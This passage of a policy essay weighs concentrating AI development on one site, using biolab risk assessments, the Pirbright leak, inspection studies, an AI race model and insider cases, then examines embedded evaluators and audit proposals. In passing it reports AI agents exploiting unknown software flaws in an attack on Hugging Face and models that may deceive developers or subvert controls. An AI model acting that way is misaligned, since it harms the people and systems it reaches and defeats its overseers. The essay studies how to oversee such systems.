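Real values for *a* and *b* would come from a risk assessment, and the assessments of one American laboratory differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, was planned to replace an ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Its scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly infectious among cattle and pigs. The National Research Council noted that the United States had been free of the disease since 1929 and had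 not allowed research on the live virus on the mainland since 1937. About 10% of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the Kansas site. Congress therefore withheld construction money until the Department of Homeland Security had assessed the risk and the Council had reviewed the assessment.

In 2010 the department called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. It had not added up the risk over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* did so using the department's own estimates, and found a nearly 70% chance that an escape would cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher. For example, the department had overlooked the daily washing of the animal pens, which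 would throw virus into the air.

The department published a new assessment in 2012 that put the chance of a release at 0.11% over 50 years. Supporters credited design changes, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012), a local news report.

We can compare the two figures by converting each to a yearly rate with the formula −ln(1 − *p*)/50, where *p* is the 50-year chance. The 2010 figure becomes 2.4% a year, or one escape every 42 years. The 2012 figure becomes about 0.0022% a year, or one every 45,000 years. The 2010 rate is about 1,100 times the 2012 rate. The real gap is wider, because the 2010 figure counts only escapes that infect an animal, while the 2012 figure counts every release.

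The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found that the design had improved and the building plans were sound, but that the new assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects". The department had treated all the events that could lead to a release as independent, which hid common-cause failures. It had also assumed very low rates of human error without basing them on published research or on experience at similar laboratories.

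Errors of this kind multiply because the chance of a release is a product of several factors. If three of those factors are each estimated ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is nearly the whole gap between the two assessments. The Council warned of this effect but did not calculate how much of the gap the effect explained. In one calculation, the department assumed a concentration of virus at least 100 times lower than laboratories normally work with.

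A single assumption, such as how often face masks fail, can change the result a lot. About half of the 70% in the 2010 assessment came from workers without masks carrying the virus out in their noses and throats. The 2012 assessment assumed that workers would always wear masks and that only 2.5% of the masks would fail. It cited a study of workers after Hurricane Katrina for that figure, but the National Research Council pointed out that about 75% of the masks in that study had failed. The Council also doubted that the masks were needed. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere did without them, and in later experiments with a few strains, a shower and a change of clothes had been enough to stop workers infecting animals in other rooms. So the 2010 figure may have been too high on this point, even though it left out other ways for the virus to escape.

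Some of the 2012 errors made the risk look larger. The department rated earthquakes and tornadoes as about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations. The Council thought the department had greatly overestimated both, partly by ignoring how strong the building would be. But if natural disasters account for nearly all of the 0.11%, the assessment implies that mistakes and equipment faults would release the virus only about once in a million years, even though the same virus, foot-and-mouth, leaked from Pirbright in 2007.

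The Council did not produce its own estimate, so we don't know which figure is more accurate. Both assessments also left out terrorism and other malicious acts, which would include any deliberate release by staff.

Nuclear engineers have had the same difficulty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* compares two calculations of the risk from a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The regulator's figure was about 100 times the industry's. The essay attributes the gap to immature models and a shortage of data, and says both have since improved. Nuclear engineers made those improvements using decades of operating experience, of which AI developers have very little.

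If the fixed rate per site in the invented example were as uncertain as the Kansas estimates, the results would vary widely. Moving from six sites to one would reduce expected accidents by 59% if the rate were 2.4% a year, but by only 0.2% if it were 0.0022%. The model is still useful for finding out which assumption a proposal depends on, but no single number from it is reliable as a forecast.

### When companies race

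The calculation so far assumes that the accident rate per unit of work is the same however many organisations are involved. Supporters of a single project think it would lower this rate, because companies that race one another cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's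 success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but nearly always will if they range from 0 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*.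 The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes fewer precautions when its rival is closer.

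The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (*µ* = 1), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (*µ* = 6), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this is a good reason to split teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

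AI companies are somewhere between the last two rows, because they publish test scores for the models they sell but keep stronger models to themselves. Nobody knows *µ*, which matters more than anything else in the table. Merging companies could prevent a disaster if they can gain a lot of speed by skipping precautions, but otherwise the danger from racing is small to begin with.

The formulas apply to two or more teams. The model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is lost speed, so a single team, with no one to race, would choose complete safety and never have a disaster. In practice, accidents happen without a race, as when workers in maximum-containment laboratories get infected. A single AI project would have accidents of that kind too, so the model covers only the extra risk that competition adds.

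Moving the companies onto one campus would not change *n*. Only a merger would reduce *n*, and in the site model it would lower *b*. If merging lowered *b* by a third in the invented example, the single site would have 0.05 accidents a year instead of 0.07.

### Rivalry with China

Merging the American companies would leave at least one foreign competitor, so *n* could fall no lower than two. If the merger also made the two sides more hostile, that could cancel the gain. When every team knows every team's capability and *µ* is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have the same 67% chance of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1.

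Forethought considers this possibility in its essay on a single Western project, starting from the idea that a larger American lead over China reduces the need to hurry. Pooling the companies' computing power could speed up American development and lengthen that lead, leaving more time to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow American development, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project might also be slower because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. And if its purpose was to beat China, politicians would find it harder to pause at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

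Forethought also doubts that a merger would remove as much domestic competition as it seems to. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Forethought expects competition to improve safety in some ways, since customers will prefer safer systems if they can tell which ones are safer.

Commenters on the essay challenged several of these points. One argued that a single project could stop to study a worrying result, such as signs that a model was deceiving its developers, because no domestic rival would overtake it. Another had seen no sign in the previous year of companies competing to be safer, and thought they would be reluctant to share commercially valuable safety research with rivals.

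Part of the disagreement is about what "centralised" means. Forethought counts development as centralised only if a single project does all the large-scale training. One critic replied that any regulation strict enough to stop a race would have to specify who could train which models and when, and that this already amounts to centralisation. The difference matters for accidents because a regulator can hold back several companies without moving any of their work.

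The same critic argued that having more projects adds risk even if they don't race. Each project that builds a very powerful AI takes a separate risk of building one that turns against people, and one such system could be enough for a catastrophe. If each of five projects had a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one did would be 23%. A defender of multiple projects replied that one success might be enough too, because a company that solved the safety problem could share its method or prove to the others that the danger was real.

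Both arguments rely on the projects being independent. If all five used similar training methods, they might share the same hidden flaw. Five projects would then be little more dangerous than one, and no more likely to find a solution. The risk also depends on how many powerful systems developers build, which is part of *W* in the site model. A single project that trained five such systems would take the risk five times.

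### Stronger attacks on a bigger target

Forethought argues that a merged project, besides attracting more serious attacks, might attract them sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. One commenter objected that this compares projects at different stages, since a merged project might be more tempting to steal from because its models were better. If the models were equally capable, a thief would gain the same from either project, but the merged one would be better defended. Forethought's side answered that if the US government put everything into one project, China would have more reason to believe that AI was decisive and would try harder to steal it, even if the models were no better than before.

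The two sides also disagreed about attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could get in. A critic pointed out that replacing three companies with one project leaves one set of software to check instead of three. Forethought's side gave the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000, which would more than triple the number of people an attacker could target. If the amount of risky work grew as fast as the staff, it would also more than triple, well above the factor of 1.8 at which a single site loses its advantage in the invented example.

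Several companies with similar models are no more secure than the weakest of them, since a thief needs to get into only one. A commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If a thief had a 50% chance against a single project and a 33% chance against each of three, the thief would have a 70% chance of getting into at least one of the three. For three projects to be as secure as the single one, each would have to keep the thief's chance to about 21%. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, but a thief who lacked the skill to get into one company would probably fail against the others too.

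Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to stop other thieves than to stop China. Better security deters weaker attackers, but China is among the most capable and would have the strongest motive. Better security might not slow the race much either, because that depends on how large each side thinks the lead is. If the Americans overestimated how easily their secrets could be stolen, they could keep rushing to protect a lead that was already safe.

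## What inspection adds

Inspection makes ordinary workplaces safer. In the best study, random visits by government inspectors cut injuries by about 9%. Nobody has shown that inspection prevents rare disasters, and biology laboratories have had accidents while under inspection. Some inspectors were checking the wrong things, and others worked for an organisation with its own reasons to keep the laboratory open. Both problems could arise at a secure AI site, even if a government could watch a few sites more closely than many, as supporters often argue.

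### How US inspectors check a pathogen laboratory

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC deals mainly with human diseases, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, deals with threats to livestock and crops. A laboratory registers with one of them for up to three years. Inspectors normally visit before the agency grants or renews the registration, and they may also arrive without warning. The laboratory must inspect itself every year as well.

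On a visit, inspectors compare the contents of the freezers with the inventory and check the records of who entered which rooms. They review the laboratory's training records, its tests of airflow and filters, and its plans for biosafety, security and emergencies, and they interview staff. The FBI separately checks the background of everyone who will have access. Afterwards the inspectors send the laboratory a list of breaches, and the laboratory has to explain how it will correct them.

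The program can suspend or revoke a registration, immediately if public health requires it. In 2019, for example, the CDC made the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick stop its work with select agents. The program can also refer a case to the health department's inspector general, who can fine an organisation up to $500,000 (more after adjustment for inflation). If the program suspects a crime, it can refer the case to the FBI.

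These powers are useful only if the program learns about a problem. A campaign group uncovered the unreported infections at Texas A&M by requesting the university's records. The CDC then suspended the university's select-agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

### What auditors found

GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported on laboratory oversight twice in 2016 and again in 2017. Its first report looked at how federal departments supervised their own high-containment laboratories. Many had incomplete or outdated safety policies, and some did not routinely send inspection results to senior officials.

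The second report was the one Klotz cites on failures to kill a pathogen before moving it. GAO found that the select-agent program treated these cases inconsistently. It had referred incidents at various laboratories for possible penalties, but not two 2014 incidents at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. Two cases are too few to prove favouritism, but they are what we would expect if inspectors found it harder to punish colleagues.

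In 2017 GAO concluded that the Federal Select Agent Program was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, since the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the program, also have laboratories that hold select agents. To reduce the conflict, APHIS, which is part of the Department of Agriculture, led inspections at the CDC, and the CDC led them at the department, but the two agencies had never assessed how well this worked. Each agency also knows that the other will soon inspect it.

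GAO also found that inspections might not target the activities with the highest risk. Laboratory staff and outside experts said that inspectors spent a lot of effort checking inventories, which took time away from biosafety. Counting vials is a weak defence even against theft, because a thief can take a trace of a pathogen, grow more and leave the count unchanged. Counting copies of model weights would likewise miss a thief who made a new copy.

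GAO compared the program with general principles of good oversight. It did not measure accidents, so its reports show weaknesses in the system but not how much harm those weaknesses caused.

### The leak at Pirbright

On August 3, 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The virus was very similar to a strain collected in Britain in 1967, which was no longer circulating in animals. Two organisations at Pirbright had been working with that strain in July. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, used small amounts, while Merial, a private company, was growing thousands of litres of it to make vaccine.

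Both organisations treated their liquid waste with acid, but that did not kill all of the virus in Merial's. Live virus could therefore enter the shared drain that led to a treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill it. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the drain had cracked pipes, intruding tree roots and manholes that did not seal. They thought that waste had probably leaked into the ground during that summer's heavy rain, and that construction lorries had then carried contaminated mud along a road past the first farm.

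The outbreak reached eight farms by the end of September. It cost the government about £47 million and farmers perhaps £100 million, mostly because officials restricted livestock movements and other countries stopped buying British meat and animals.

The people responsible for the site had known for years that the drain needed work. The institute, Merial and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had discussed replacing it but could not agree on who should pay.

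Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories, but it also paid for much of the institute's research and bought the site's diagnostic tests and vaccine. It could have refused to renew the licences until someone repaired the drain, but that would have interrupted work it needed, and it might have had to pay for the repair.

After the outbreak, a review led by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of HSE's governing body, recommended a regulator with no stake in the laboratories. HSE took over the inspections in 2008. Contractors had already relined the drain by November 2007, when a faulty valve at Merial probably let live virus into it again. The relined drain contained the virus. The government later paid for new high-containment buildings.

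We can't tell how much the change of regulator helped, because the drain and the buildings improved over the same period. But the case is a warning for any plan to put several AI companies on one campus, because Pirbright's two tenants shared the drain that failed.

### A randomised study of inspections

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces can therefore look more dangerous than others even if the visits help. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by using inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random in high-injury industries between 1996 and 2006. The study compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that it could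 have picked but did not.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The benefit lasted at least four years after the year of the inspection. Levine and colleagues estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in injury costs over five years, and they found no sign that it reduced jobs, sales or a company's chance of survival. They counted injuries from insurance claims, which are a better source than a company's own log because an inspection might prompt the company to record injuries more completely.

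This is good evidence that inspection can prevent common accidents, but weak evidence about rare ones. Researchers would need about 800,000 laboratory-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the same 9.4% reduction in infections at BSL-3 laboratories, starting from the rate of 0.43% a year calculated earlier. The roughly 200 laboratories in Klotz's count would take almost 4,000 years to provide that much data. Even if inspection halved the rate, detecting the effect would take more than a century.

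Minor injuries and disasters may not have the same causes. An inspector can quickly spot a missing machine guard, but disasters often come from a combination of faults that each look harmless. At BP's Texas City refinery, the personal injury rate was falling before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had wrongly taken that rate as a sign that the plant was under control.

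Inspection could have caught some causes of the 2026 AI incidents. An inspector with a checklist could have found that Anthropic's test machines were online. The inspector probably would not have found the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents used, but might have asked why staff had let a test continue after an alarm.

California's inspectors could also order repairs and impose fines. The study is therefore weaker evidence about inspectors who can only write reports, like nearly all those now working in AI companies.

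### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see most AI models only shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. The alternative is an embedded examiner, an outside inspector who works inside a company or laboratory with continuing access, as examiners already do at banks and nuclear power plants.

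In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove confidential details.

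The first results came on November 5, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR probably would not have published the second finding if it had been afraid of the company.

However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but removed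 nothing from it. Those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. As examiners see more, the public may be able to check a smaller share of what they rely on.

METR also has no power to stop Anthropic's work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to the company. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar connections might have to decline an audit.

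### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on narrower terms than he had promised.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It can choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

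Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The limit on publication matters for accidents because some of the models in the July attack were unreleased.

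The rules on talking to staff could also hide problems. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

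An examiner who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff might have passed on the warning signs that OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face attack. An examiner who saw only selected transcripts and documents would have been less likely to do so.

### The White House accord and the federal proposals

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 but have not agreed on when the auditor has to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline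 by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit had not begun.

Congress has considered stronger powers. In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). That limit would make it hard to close a site over a maintenance fault comparable to a cracked drain.

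*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned November document that takes its hazard levels from biosafety and nuclear safety, proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. It also proposes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, but it does not explicitly empower the examiners to publish their findings or halt a training run.

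| Inspectors | Access | Power to publish | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent program | Any registered laboratory, with or without notice | Yearly totals, without naming laboratories | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Yes, but Anthropic can remove confidential details | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, with redactions and other limits | No |
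| Auditors under the White House accord | Left to each company | None guaranteed | No |
| Senate draft, as reported in September | Proof of reasonable steps, on demand | Not reported | Government could block unsafe models |
| November framework | Full access to facilities and models | Not specified | Not specified |

Illinois already has a binding rule that, from 2028, will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

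The auditors will also need something definite to check. A select-agent inspector can compare an airflow reading with a standard. But Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Auditors can already verify simpler things, such as whether a test machine is offline and whether anyone answered an alarm.

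### Would fewer sites make inspection better?

Fewer sites would allow deeper inspection. Few people have the skills to inspect them, and those who do need time to learn how a company's systems fit together. If a country had 24 qualified examiners, it could put four at each of six sites or all 24 at one. A team of 24 could cover nights and include specialists in networks or training.

Keeping sensitive information in fewer outside offices would also help. METR (2026) reported two security near misses. In March, thieves stole a key to its accounts for public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Examiners who work only on the site's own machines create less of this risk, and they can work this way at several sites as well as at one.

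Inspectors risk becoming dependent on the people they inspect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors stationed at each nuclear plant but moves each inspector after at most seven years, partly to keep them objective. A country with a single AI site would have no other site to move its inspectors to.

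Even an examiner with the power to close a site may hesitate to use it. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for a safety check, but the commission let it run for about six more weeks. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the delay. Davis-Besse was one of about 100 American reactors, and a regulator might hesitate more to close a country's only AI site.

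Payment creates another kind of dependence. Anthropic also employs the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

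*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in India that supports Anthropic's view. It covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A government could make the same changes for AI companies without moving any computers, but random assignment needs several companies and several auditors.

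A single project run by the government would repeat the problem at Pirbright, with the state as developer, customer and inspector. A milder version already exists under an executive order from June 2026, which has the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for dangerous hacking abilities in AI models and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers.

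The United States has a precedent for inspecting its own secret sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. The board is independent of the department. It publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one, but it cannot order a plant to close. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress had to change the law to protect that access.

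## Insider risk when access is concentrated

Walls, guards and airlocks do little to stop people who are authorized to enter. Concentrating dangerous work gives a security team fewer places to watch, but it also puts more of that work within each insider's reach. Concentration reduces insider risk only if it cuts the number of people with access, limits what each of them can reach, or improves supervision.

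Suppose six sites each give 200 people access to something dangerous, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them misuses it is about 11% a year. Moving all 1,200 people to one site doesn't change that chance. The expected harm could rise sixfold if the damage depends on how much the person can reach, but not if one vial or one copy of the model weights is enough to do the same damage. If the new site gives only 200 people access, the chance of misuse falls to about 2% a year.

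### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, acting alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

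Much of the evidence against Ivins concerns access. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores that he had created and kept, and investigators say they ruled out everyone else who could have used it. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and couldn't give them a convincing reason. They found 14 withdrawals from the flask that he had not recorded, and couldn't account for about 220 millilitres. As for motive, his anthrax vaccine programme was failing before the attacks and revived after them.

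The genetic evidence is weaker than the department said. The National Research Council concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had found four telltale mutations in 8 of 1,070 samples and traced all eight to Ivins's flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's spores. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check this, but nobody did them. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results. Neither the Council nor GAO judged Ivins's guilt or reviewed the rest of the evidence.

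The failures in screening Ivins matter even if he was innocent. A judge-authorised panel of psychiatrists and other experts found that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance when he started in 1980. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he left this history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist and signed waivers that opened his records. The background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read the records. Colleagues saw him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory but did not report it.

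The Army gave Ivins a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and let him work with the strain used in the letters until November 2007. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that the FBI may not have wanted to alert him by starting a formal review. If so, catching the suspect conflicted with protecting the laboratory. The FBI had also spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. It eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask.

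### Three cases at maximum-containment laboratories

Ivins worked with anthrax at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3). BSL-4 laboratories have had insider cases too, though none of the three below is known to have infected anyone.

In July 2019, officials escorted two married scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and Keding Cheng, out of Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. The government dismissed them in January 2021. Files it published in 2024 show that managers had been worried since autumn 2018, when they learned that a Chinese patent named Qiu as an inventor. The laboratory still sent live Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in March 2019, in a shipment Qiu had helped arrange. Canada's intelligence service later concluded that Qiu had concealed close ties to Chinese institutions. Police had charged neither scientist when the files came out. The people who knew of the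 concerns about Qiu failed to stop other managers from approving the shipment, and once it was approved, the laboratory's physical barriers were irrelevant.

The second case happened at the Integrated Research Facility, a laboratory that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs on the Fort Detrick base. An unnamed official told Fox News that a researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute* dates this to early March 2025 and reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, learned of it only weeks later. NIH halted all experiments there on April 29, and the researcher lost the job, according to the official. In June, Maryland's members of Congress asked about the progress of an FBI investigation, Baltimore Fishbowl (2025) reported. The public account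 comes mostly from officials, one of them anonymous, and leaves open whether anyone had noticed a warning beforehand. A background check would be unlikely to predict a future quarrel. Internal reporting clearly failed if the director did not learn of the incident for weeks.

Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because it looks like wear. In February 2026, NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana reported a possible exposure to Crimean-Congo fever virus through a hole in a glove, according to Mountain Journal. The hole appeared while someone was changing animal cages. There is no suggestion of tampering, but a laboratory that records every torn glove as an accident would miss one torn deliberately.

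The third case also involves Rocky Mountain Laboratories. On June 2, 2026, federal authorities arrested Vincent Munster, who led virus research there, and Claude Kwe, a research fellow. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to smuggle mpox virus into the United States and lying to border agents, who had stopped them at Detroit's airport in January on their way back from the Republic of Congo. Both men are presumed innocent. According to the complaint, they lacked the right documents and falsely described the samples as for diagnostic use. In KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, several scientists said the samples were probably for developing diagnostic tests.

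The FBI tested 20 vials and found that 17 contained inactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two held only human DNA, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). A former senior CDC official told KFF Health News that inactivated samples carry no risk and that such lapses used to bring a reprimand. The committee's chairman, Senator Rand Paul, alleges a pattern, going back at least a decade, of treating transport rules as negotiable. Paul has long accused government virologists of recklessness, and scientists who spoke to KFF Health News see the arrests as part of a political campaign. NIH has suspended both men while it investigates.

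If the charges are true, border agents caught what the laboratory's own controls had missed. If they are false, hunting for insiders also did harm here, because one of the world's leading groups studying dangerous viruses lost its leader during an Ebola epidemic.

### Screening and watching the staff

A personnel reliability programme is meant to spot people who have become a risk and to stop anyone from acting alone. The US military runs such programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. Investigators check a candidate's criminal record, finances and past, and doctors review their physical and mental health. Colleagues and supervisors must then report worrying behaviour for as long as the person has access. Some sites add a two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with the most dangerous material.

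After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered extending these programmes to every laboratory with select agents. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against it in 2009. It found that the evidence that the programmes stop insiders was too weak to justify the burden on research. It preferred to improve the existing checks and encourage scientists to take responsibility for one another's conduct. GAO reported the same year that nobody had evaluated the programmes' effect. Since 2013, regulators have required a lighter version, in which laboratories with the most dangerous select agents assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards.

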